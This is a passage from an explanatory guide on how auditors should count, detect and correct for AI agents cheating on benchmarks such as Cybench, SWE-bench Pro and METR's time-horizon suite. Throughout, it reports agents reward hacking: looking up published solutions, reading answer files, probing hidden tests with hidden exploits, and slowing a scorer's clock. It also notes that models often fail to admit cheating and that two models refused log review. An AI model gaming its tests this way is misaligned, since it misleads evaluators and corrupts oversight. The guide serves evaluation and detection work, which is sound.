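| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | about 32% | 73.0% |

In all three cases the attainable score is well above the earned score, so the apparent inflation depends heavily on which one the auditor uses as the baseline. On SWE-bench Pro, the original score is 2.7 times the earned score but only 1.2 times the attainable score. On Cybench, Opus 4.8's original score is slightly below its attainable score, so cheating distorted the record of how the model got its passes but did not exaggerate its ability.

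### Closing the flaw and running the test again

An instruction not to use a shortcut leaves the shortcut available, so it works only if the model follows it. Removing the shortcut is more reliable, provided that the fix works and doesn't change what the test measures.

CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web servers, illustrates both conditions. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two major repairs. In three tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had been contacted. Agents based on GPT-4o contacted it themselves. The developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%. This repair removes false passes without changing the intended task.

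The other repair affected nine tasks in which the agent had to extract data from a database. The old grader looked for a delay command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran. The new grader requires data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The new grader is closer to the stated goal but also stricter, so some of that drop may come from agents that had made a genuine attack work but had not gone on to extract anything. Both percentages are the largest drops, so an auditor shouldn't apply them to an average agent.

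Repairs can fail, too. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the hack rate by more than half. Someone therefore still needs to check the transcripts from a rerun on a repaired benchmark. Agents may switch to another route when one is closed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about web search and version history, which can both lead to the same fix.

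The size of the drop also varies between harnesses. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58% on SWE-bench Pro after the researchers removed the later version history. Jain found a drop of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, even though Cursor had blocked the web as well. Jain notes that the gap depends on the prompt, and that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. An auditor therefore can't subtract the drop measured in one harness from a score obtained in another.

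The figures for Opus 4.6 also show that a rerun doesn't always give the higher baseline. The model had opened the commit containing the reference fix in 4.67% of tasks, so discarding those passes would have lowered its score by at most 4.67 points, while the rerun lowered it by 6.87. The model may have got help from the commit history in other ways, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

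Some evaluators block the known ways of inflating a score before the first run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a harness that has no network access and no version history from after the original bug report. A score obtained this way can serve as an attainable baseline for a run of the same model without these restrictions, if the other settings match. The restrictions can also make the model fail some tasks it would have solved legitimately, since an agent without the internet can't consult online documentation.

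### Using a cleaner subset or fresh tasks

An auditor who can't repair the benchmark may be able to leave out the bad tasks. There can be good reasons to exclude a task that are unrelated to cheating. For example, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* identifies tasks in SWE-bench Verified where even a correct fix fails because the test environment is faulty.

Choosing the subset by its results can inflate the legitimate score. In the Cybench study, an auditor might drop the five challenges that no model solved cleanly without a warning. The solve rate would rise from 26% to 33%, and the multiplier would fall from 1.6 to 1.3, although no model had solved any more challenges. A safer criterion is one the auditor can apply before looking at any model's score, such as whether a published solution exists. The auditor also has to recalculate the inflated score on the same subset,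 or the two scores won't be comparable.

Fresh tasks keep a model from answering from memory, which neither a sealed harness nor an instruction can do. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested for remembered answers on SWE-bench Verified. Experts showed each bug report piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and checked whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall material from the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The corrected 76.2% for IQuest-Coder-V1 may therefore include remembered answers, as may any other score on these public tasks.

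A commenter in the Hacker News thread recommended SWE-rebench, which collects new tasks every month so that a model can be tested on problems that appeared after its release. Cursor prefers tasks from private code for a similar reason. Fresh tasks are good evidence of what a model can do, but they are weak evidence of how much of a particular old score it earned, because they may be easier or harder than the old tasks. If a model scores 81% on the old set and 60% on the new one, the old score isn't necessarily inflated by 21 points.

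### Is it cheating if nobody forbade it?

The first condition of the Cybench study did not forbid web search, so one could object that a model that searched for a solution did nothing wrong, and that 83% is simply Opus 4.8's score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* defends an agent in a similar position. The agent had to repair a security flaw that a later code change had reintroduced, and it looked up the original fix in the version history. The paper calls this "a perfectly reasonable strategy" that a human developer would also use, and blames the benchmark for including the answer.

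The objection is right about blame. Without a rule or instruction against looking up the answer, "retrieved the answer" would often be a fairer label than "cheated". But as with o3's copied repairs, blame is a separate question from what the pass shows. A real target rarely comes with a published solution, so a score that depends on finding one will not predict how the agent performs without it. If the evaluator wanted to know how well an agent finds existing solutions, the same pass would count in full. Jain likewise accepts that some tests should allow open access, and asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure and describe the setup clearly when they report results.

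The auditor therefore has to state a rule of legitimacy before counting, so that the rule can't be chosen to suit the result. Kouremetis and colleagues allow searches for general techniques but treat a search for the solution to a particular challenge as cheating, even if it returns nothing. If a model finds nothing and then solves the challenge by itself, its pass still counts as cheated. The solve rate could be higher under a rule that removed only passes in which the search had helped.

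*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter rule in advance, barring agents from fetching anything from the web or inspecting the version history. Where the researchers can't disable the history commands, they search the transcripts and count any pass that used one as a failure. The rule is easy to apply, but it also fails an agent that looked at the history and found nothing useful. Another drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that agents can no longer open the links or images in some bug reports.

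Stating the rule turns much of the dispute over the word "cheating" into a disagreement about what to measure. Almost all of Opus 4.8's 19 passes in the unwarned run may count if any online source is allowed, but only eight count under the rule that Kouremetis and colleagues applied.

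## How should runs that cheated be counted?

After using a rule of legitimacy to identify which passes were cheated, an auditor still has to decide how to score those runs. The auditor can count them as failures, count them as successes, drop them, or give them a reference score. The choice barely changes the score on some benchmarks, but for one OpenAI model the highest result was more than twenty times the lowest.

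### Four rules and what they assume

As before, N is the number of tasks, S the number of clean passes and C the number of cheated passes. The last column shows the result of each rule for Claude Opus 4.8's unwarned Cybench run, which had eight clean passes and 11 cheated passes on 23 challenges.

| Cheated passes are | Score | Assumption about those tasks | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | S / N | An honest run would have passed none of them | 8 of 23, or 35% |
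| Successes | (S + C) / N | An honest run would have passed all of them | 19 of 23, or 83% |
| Dropped | S / (N − C) | An honest run would have passed them at the same rate as the other tasks | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| Given a reference score r | (S + rC) / N | An honest run would have scored r on each | 35% to 83%, depending on r |

All four rules are versions of one formula. If q is the share of the cheated tasks that the model would have passed honestly, its honest score is (S + qC) / N, assuming the tasks it failed would have stayed failures. Counting cheated passes as failures sets q to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping them also assumes a value for q, which is S / (N − C), the model's clean pass rate on the remaining tasks. With that value, the formula simplifies to S / (N − C).

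An auditor who drops runs also has to decide what to do with failed attempts to cheat. If the auditor also drops Opus 4.8's four failed attempts, only its eight clean passes remain, and its score becomes 100%.

Dropping cheated runs inflates the score when a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and a model working honestly would pass 54 of the easy tasks and four of the hard ones, for a score of 58%. But it cheats to pass 30 of the hard tasks and honestly passes one of the other ten. Counting the cheated passes as failures gives 55%, which is close to the honest score. Dropping them gives 55 out of 70, or 79%. If the model had cheated on 30 easy tasks instead, dropping those runs would give 31 out of 70, or 44%, which is too low.

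With real models, the direction of the error is harder to predict. In the Cybench study, the unwarned runs of the 21 models compared earlier give a pass rate of 27% if cheated passes count as failures, 32% if they are dropped and 42% if they count as successes. The same models cleanly passed 36% with the standard instruction, so dropping the cheated passes came closest but still gave too low a rate. Dropping them might have been expected to make the rate too high, because about half came from five challenges that no model passed cleanly without a warning.

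### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

The widest published spread comes from a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) gave results under three of the four rules, as time horizons rather than percentages.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. A two-hour horizon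 means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any b.

A time horizon can be far more sensitive to the counting rule than an average score. Counting cheated passes as successes instead of failures raises an average by C / N, to at most 100%, but a horizon has no upper limit. With b set to 1 for simplicity, an agent that passes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that passes 95% has a horizon of about 304 hours. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so a few runs could have a large effect on the estimate. METR warns that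 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

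| Cheating attempts are | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. METR normally runs each task six times, so the model had apparently cheated in every usable run on those tasks. The fitted curve then extends well past most of the remaining data, and the top of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

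The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the estimate might vary if counting cheating as failure is the right rule. It doesn't account for doubt about the rule itself, and the result with cheating counted as success lies far outside the interval.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It therefore did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

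Some of the uncertainty would have been there without any cheating. An earlier METR report put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower was less than five. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and a test that the best models have nearly saturated. But with cheating attempts dropped, the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 900.

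Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes instead of failures multiplied its time horizon by about 24 or more. Other choices in METR's method have smaller effects. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind the estimates. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

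Like Jain, METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might show a narrower spread in another setup.

### GPT-5.4 and later models

GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, seems to have had a much smaller spread, but the evidence is weak. An AI-generated news article by Smith gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours if reward hacks count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes, and attributes the results to an unnamed observer. METR's page confirms that it added GPT-5.4 to its chart on April 10, 2026, but the page's text doesn't give this pair of figures. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4's horizon is less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's, which is about 12 hours, when hacks count as failures, and slightly longer than it when they count as successes.

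As of September 2026, the update log on METR's page listed neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the later GPT-6 Astra. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. GPT-5.6 Sol's absence fits METR's June verdict. GPT-6 Astra's absence is harder to interpret, because METR also says it has limited capacity and may skip some models.

METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new capability results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should help with the limited data above 16 hours, but a counting rule is still necessary because a model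 can cheat on a long task too.

METR also continues to use other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

### A benchmark where the rule hardly mattered

In *OWE-Bench*, published in November 2026, Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, for 2,912 trials. They found an attempt to exploit the benchmark in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Most attempts earned nothing. A separate program graded the work offline with its own clean copy of the checking code, so no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

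Eight of the 38 trials had earned a reward above zero, and Cole and colleagues set those rewards to zero. In six of them, the agent had to write a program that turned unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, but its program returned stored copies of public examples or parts of them. Three of these six were already worth nothing on the leaderboard, where 0% is the score for copying the public example. The other three were worth 3 to 21 points each. In the remaining two trials, the agent kept temporary data in memory outside the area the task allowed.

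The change lowered the means of Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 by 0.13 points each and those of the other affected models by 0.03 or less. No model changed rank, because the smallest gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard was 0.4 points, three times the largest correction. The corrections were small partly because each model's mean covers 208 equally weighted trials, so even a perfect score on one trial contributes less than half a point.

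Even here, if Cole and colleagues had dropped every trial with an attempt to cheat, Argon would have had only one trial left on a task that involved speeding up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. Argon wrote special shortcuts for publicly known functions in seven of its eight trials on that task, and all seven failed the hidden checks.

Cole and colleagues also released the original scores with their audit data, so readers can apply a different rule. Readers might want to do so for the two memory cases, where the agents had to speed up a piece of software for a graphics processor. Cole and colleagues don't know how much of the reward came from the forbidden memory, so setting the whole reward to zero may remove credit for some honest work. One of these trials accounts for all of GLM-5.3's loss of 0.13 points.

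### Giving a flagged run the base model's score

On some benchmarks an agent can score above zero without achieving anything. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model on a chosen benchmark. Before any training by the agents, the base models had a weighted average score of 7.5% across seven benchmarks. When an AI judge flagged a run for training on the test data or submitting a different model, the run received the base model's score. This amounts to assuming that an honest run would have produced no improvement.

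This assumption matters most when the flags are concentrated. The judge raised 23 flags in the extended evaluation, and 12 of them were for the 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, which still came first with an average of 23.2%. Eight of those 12 flags were for HumanEval, a coding test. Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on HumanEval, three for each of four base models, so up to eight of the results behind its 24.7% average there may be base-model scores. That average is therefore poor evidence of how well Opus 4.6 can train a model to write code. Its overall score depends less on HumanEval but includes some of the same substituted results.

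A reference score can also be too generous. An agent using Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model that the rules prohibited after its own training attempts had failed. An honest but broken submission could have scored below the base model, in which case the agent would have done better by cheating. The official scoring procedure described in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) removes this advantage by raising any score below the base model's to match it.

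The same paper uses a smaller version called PostTrainBench-Lite, in which 0 is the base model's score and 1 is the score of the developer's own tuned model. Invalid runs get 0, so counting a run as a failure is the same as giving it the base model's score. Similarly, 0% on OWE-Bench's leaderboard is the baseline, usually the score of the unchanged starting solution. On PostTrainBench's original scale, however, zero would be a penalty, because it is lower than the score for leaving the base model unchanged. An auditor who writes that cheated runs "scored zero" therefore has to say what zero means on that scale.

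### When one number is enough

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, counting cheated passes as successes rather than failures raises the score by C / N, the number of cheated passes divided by the total number of runs. Once the runs are labeled, an auditor can calculate this difference and compare it with the statistical uncertainty, the gaps between models and any threshold that a decision depends on. If it is much smaller than all of these, one headline score is enough, provided that the auditor also states the counting rule and the number of cheated runs. OWE-Bench meets this standard. Its largest correction was 0.13 points, while the leading model's 95% interval ran from 46.2% to 63.0%.

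If the rules for counting cheating runs would lead a reader to different conclusions, the auditor should report the results side by side. GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours, but would be far ahead of it beyond 270 hours. This spread shows that the test could not establish what the model can do, and that the model cheated where honest runs mattered most to the measurement. Reporting only 11.3 hours would hide both facts, even though METR reached that figure by its standard method.

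Averaging the results under different rules wouldn't help. For Opus 4.8 on Cybench, the midpoint of 35% and 83% is 59%, which amounts to guessing that the model could have honestly solved half of the tasks it cheated on. Nothing in the run supports that guess. Another run with the shortcut forbidden or removed would test it and, where affordable, would give better evidence than any of the four rules.

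Risk assessors need to be especially careful with the failure rule because it gives the lowest score of the four and so can make a capable model look safe. If a model crosses a danger threshold only when its cheated passes count as successes, the assessor needs other evidence before ruling the danger out, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the success rule doesn't give a strict upper limit, as Opus 4.8's 87% with the standard instruction showed.

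### Fixing the rule in advance

An auditor should fix the counting rule, like the rule of legitimacy, before seeing any results. A developer has a reason to prefer the success rule when it wants to advertise a model's ability, and the failure rule when it has to show that the model is not dangerous. METR already had a standard rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have little reason to suspect that it picked 11.3 hours to suit a conclusion. A rule fixed in advance protects against that kind of selection but, as METR rightly said, it can still produce a number that nobody should rely on.

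If the plan counts cheating as failure, the auditor should specify whether that rule covers every attempt or only those that affected the grade. Cole and colleagues, for example, set a trial to zero only if the exploit reached the work the grader assessed. An agent that tries an exploit and then undoes it adds to their count of attempts but can keep its score. If the plan allows dropped runs, the auditor should specify what happens when a task loses all of them. If it uses a reference score, the auditor should name the score and explain why an honest run would plausibly have earned it.

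On public leaderboards, dropping cheated runs also rewards cheating, because a model that cheats on the tasks it can't solve gets a higher average than one that tries them honestly and fails. Counting cheated runs as failures removes that reward. It will underestimate some models, but a developer can fix this by submitting a clean run.

If an auditor finds a kind of cheating that the plan didn't foresee, changing the rule is reasonable as long as the write-up explains why and also reports the result under the original rule. Releasing the original grade and the cheating label for every run, as Cole and colleagues did for the attempts they found, lets readers see how much the change affected the result.

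## How far can the labels "cheated" and "clean" be trusted?

All four counting rules start from a list of cheated runs, so any mistake in that list carries over into the score. In the Cybench study by Kouremetis and colleagues, each model attempted 23 challenges, so a single cheated pass mislabeled as clean raises a model's solve rate by more than four percentage points.

### The four-stage pipeline

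Kouremetis and colleagues had 1,518 transcripts to label, containing about 168,000 messages.

In the first stage, a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each full transcript and compared every tool call with a written list of forbidden and permitted actions. It then labeled the transcript cheated or clean and cited the actions behind any finding of cheating. Some distinctions in the list are subtle. For example, an agent cheats if it reads the answer file on its own machine, but not if it gets the server it is attacking to reveal the same file.

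The researchers didn't measure the judge's accuracy in advance. They relied on results from ScopeJudge, a tool some of them had built earlier to judge whether an agent stays within the limits of a security test. They then read several hundred transcripts to see where the judge went wrong. The judge did well on short transcripts but missed more of the cheating in those with over 100 messages, which was a serious weakness because the average transcript had about 111. In the runs without a warning, the median cheating agent started cheating 42% of the way through, so the evidence was often in the middle of a long transcript.

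The researchers added a second stage, a pattern search, to catch what the judge had missed. In one run, for example, the judge overlooked an attempt to find answer files at step 200. It also missed a web search that combined a competition's name with other terms. The pattern search scanned every transcript for competition names, for words like "writeup" in search queries, and for commands that look for or open answer files. It flagged every match, including many from legitimate attacks.

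The judge's and the program's findings were then compared, and any label they agreed on was kept. When only the program had flagged an action, the judge reviewed that action again in context. It cleared many of these flags because the suspicious command was part of a legitimate attack on the server.

Finally, a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements, spot-checked medium-confidence verdicts and validated the flagged actions. The reviewer paid particular attention to honest attacks that looked like cheating.

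This design is good at removing false accusations but weaker against cheating that both the judge and the program miss, because no person has to check a label when the two agree. The program probably caught most web searches for solutions, and 161 of the 167 unwarned runs with cheating involved the web. But an unfamiliar trick late in a long transcript could have passed both checks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an even narrower check on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. A judge looks for forbidden web addresses in the agent's logs and marks the matching runs for review. A person can confirm these flags quickly, but the check will not find an answer copied from an unlisted site.

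The "cheated" labels in the Cybench study therefore have better support than the "clean" ones, and the solve rate is calculated from the "clean" ones. Kouremetis and colleagues don't report how many labels each stage changed, how often the final labels are wrong, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

The judge was also one of the 22 models under test, and five of the others came from the same developer, Anthropic. Without a warning, Anthropic's models attempted to cheat 44.2% of the time, the highest rate of any developer, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A second judge from another company would have been a better safeguard.

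### Why three audits of Cybench disagree

Published rates of cheating on Cybench differ more than a hundredfold. Hamin and Edelman give CAISI's figure of 0.3%. Kouremetis and colleagues found 37.1%, and they cite Meerkat, an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which found 3.4%. The table shows what each audit counted.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successes due to cheating | All logs | 0.3% (lower bound) |
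| Meerkat | Successes from published solutions or overwritten tests | 464 successful transcripts | 3.4% (16) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% (78) |
| The same, standard instruction | Passes with any sign of cheating | 204 passes | 14.7% (30) |
| The same, severe instruction | Passes with any sign of cheating | 185 passes | 5.9% (11) |

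Kouremetis and colleagues summarise the earlier work as finding cheating in "0.3–3.4% of traces", but CAISI divided by all logs and Meerkat only by successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues' own unwarned rate is about 15% of all attempts, which is the figure to compare with CAISI's. Their 37.1% is a share of passes, so it should be compared with Meerkat's 3.4%, and is about eleven times as high.

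Different definitions of cheating explain part of the remaining difference. CAISI counted only successes that were due to cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat counted web searches only when the agent had demonstrably downloaded a solution, while their own rule also covers searches that found nothing. They also partly attribute their higher figures to counting failed attempts, but that can't explain the 37.1%, which includes only passes.

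The instruction probably matters more. With the same models, challenges and tools, the severe instruction cut the share of cheated passes from 37.1% to 5.9%, which is less than twice Meerkat's rate. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already have included warnings by default. If the agents in Meerkat's transcripts were given such a warning, it may explain most of the gap between Meerkat's rate and the 37.1%.

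Newer models and ready-made search tools probably account for some of the gap with CAISI's results, since its cheating agents used their coding tools to go online. Kouremetis and colleagues also used only challenges of medium difficulty, which models may cheat on more often than easy ones. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the three audits, so their separate contributions are unknown. A statement such as "3% of Cybench passes are cheated" means little without the models, tools, instructions and definition of cheating used to produce it.

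### How accurate are model judges?

A judge's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of cheated runs it flags, and its specificity, the share of clean runs it does not flag. A specificity of 95% therefore means a false-positive rate of 5%. Measuring either one requires transcripts whose correct labels are known.

METR (2025) built such a collection, called MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. Each AI judge read a transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best judge, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, which means it had a 96% chance of scoring a random cheated run above a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judge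 caught 87% of the reward hacking.

Some of the missed cheating was blatant. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead slowed the clock that the scorer used to time it. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

The 87% may be too favourable. METR found its examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and model-assisted screening, so the test doesn't include cheating that all three methods missed. METR also left out runs with other kinds of misconduct, which made the test easier for the judge. The estimates are also noisy because there were only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. The interval for o4-mini's AUROC, for instance, ran from 0.79 to 0.89.

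Newer results look better. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson published *How reliably can AI audit AI?* as a blog post about a pilot study in which they reran METR's test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models. They found that the strongest judges caught "nearly all" reward hacking at a false-positive rate of 5%. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. In November, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs. Its details match those of the pilot study.

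OpenTools credits the 98% to GPT-5, the same model that caught 87% in METR's own test, so a better judge can't explain the difference. Because METR released only 7,179 of the transcripts, the two tests probably used different examples. There are also so few cases of reward hacking that a handful can change the result by several percentage points.

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends heavily on how common cheating is. A judge with METR's figures would catch 87% of cheated runs and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. At CAISI's rate of cheating, 1,000 logs would include three cheated runs. The judge would catch two or three of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly 19 flags in 20 would be wrong. Among the 210 unwarned passes in the Cybench study, it would catch about 68 of the 78 cheated ones and raise about seven false alarms, so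 nine flags in ten would be right. Where cheating is rare, people have to check every flag, as CAISI's staff did for successful cases.

A judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of transcript. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 examples from six collections, and the best had an AUROC of 0.962. Most of the examples were short, but two of the collections, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. TRACE, by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, consists of human-verified coding-agent transcripts and covers 54 kinds of reward hacking. On those two collections, the four strongest judges with complete results were right 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% on the others. The share of cheated runs they caught was also 25 to 28 percentage points lower.

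Quan and colleagues caution that the collections differ in many ways besides length, so tool use may not be the cause. The true gap could also be wider, because they left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and judges in the Cybench study had trouble with long transcripts. Their counts imply that all 153 excluded examples came from MALT, which lost more than a quarter of its 572.

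The judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning from the transcripts, the AUROC of a small Qwen model rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while the stronger Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. When Qwen Flash judged excerpts that a model had picked out as suspicious, its AUROC was 0.958 if it had chosen the excerpts itself and 0.879 if GPT-5 Nano had chosen them. An error rate applies to the whole procedure, including the prompt and any filtering, so it will not carry over if an auditor keeps the model and changes the rest.

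### Do models admit to cheating?

Asking an agent whether it cheated can't reliably replace reading its transcript, though it would be much less work. AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, and often had not mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

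A model might accurately report that it downloaded a published solution and still deny that this was cheating. Auditors may therefore get more useful answers by asking what it did than by asking whether it cheated. A confession at least shows where to look in the transcript, but a denial is weak evidence of a clean run.

Searching the transcripts for signs that the model knew it was cheating doesn't work well either. In the Cybench runs with the severe instruction, Kouremetis and colleagues found 43 attempts to cheat, and in only seven had the model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Even then, an isolated remark can mislead. In one of the seven, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution around message 147 and told itself not to read it. About 80 messages later, having failed to solve the challenge, it opened the solution and used it.

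Sometimes the harness is at fault and the agent did nothing wrong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, and used a model-assisted tool called Docent to inspect logs from four of the benchmarks. They found ordinary cheating, such as agents looking up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. They also found that data had leaked into one of the agent set-ups for τ-bench's airline tasks, and threw out all the results from that set-up. A judge that looks only for misconduct by the agent could label every pass from that set-up clean.

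Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only after paying for the full evaluation. Reading a few transcripts from a small trial run could reveal such a fault earlier. They released the logs publicly, so other people can check the labels.

### Correcting the count for labelling errors

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can estimate how many passes were really cheated, even without knowing which ones. Hall and Thompson similarly consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

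Suppose that a share p of the passes were cheated. The judge flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity, and it also wrongly flags a fraction of the clean passes equal to 1 − specificity. The total flagged share is therefore

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the standard correction for an imperfect test, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

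true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and a judge flags 18 of those passes (30%) as cheated. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true share of cheated passes is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, or 15 passes. As a check, the judge would flag on average 13.5 of the 15 cheated passes and 4.5 of the 45 clean ones, for a total of 18. The corrected solve rate is 45%, three points higher than the 42% the auditor would get by treating every flag as correct.

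The answer depends on the error rates, as the next table shows for the same 18 flags.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated cheated passes | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 15 | 45% |
| 87% (METR's best judge) | 95% | 18 | 42% |
| 98% (as OpenTools reports) | 95% | 16 | 44% |
| 65% | 95% | 25 | 35% |
| 90% | 80% | 9 | 51% |

The last two rows are hypothetical, but errors of that size are plausible on long agent transcripts. Missed cheating makes the solve rate look too high and false alarms make it look too low, so an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to correct the count. The formula can even give a negative number of cheated passes. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of clean examples. At that rate, it would flag about 21 of 60 honest passes, which is more than the 18 flagged here. The negative result suggests that the error rate doesn't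 apply to these transcripts.

When cheating is rare, the correction is too unreliable to use, because it depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which few auditors know to within one percentage point. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 87% flags 5.3% of runs. The estimated share of runs that cheated is 0.4% if the judge's specificity is 95%, 1.6% if it is 96%, and below zero if it is 94%.

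Checking every flag by hand removes this problem if the reviewers make no mistakes, because no false positives remain. The formula then reduces to the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. It also shows that missed cases are unlikely to explain CAISI's low rate on Cybench. If a tool caught 87% of the cheated successes, a measured rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.34%. For the true rate to be 15%, the tool would have to miss about 98% of the cheated successes.

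The correction can't determine what counts as cheating or which of the 18 flags are wrong. Using it to compare two models is also risky. If one model writes much longer transcripts, the judge may miss more of its cheating, and applying the same error rates to both models would then understate how much that model cheats.

### What to disclose about the labels

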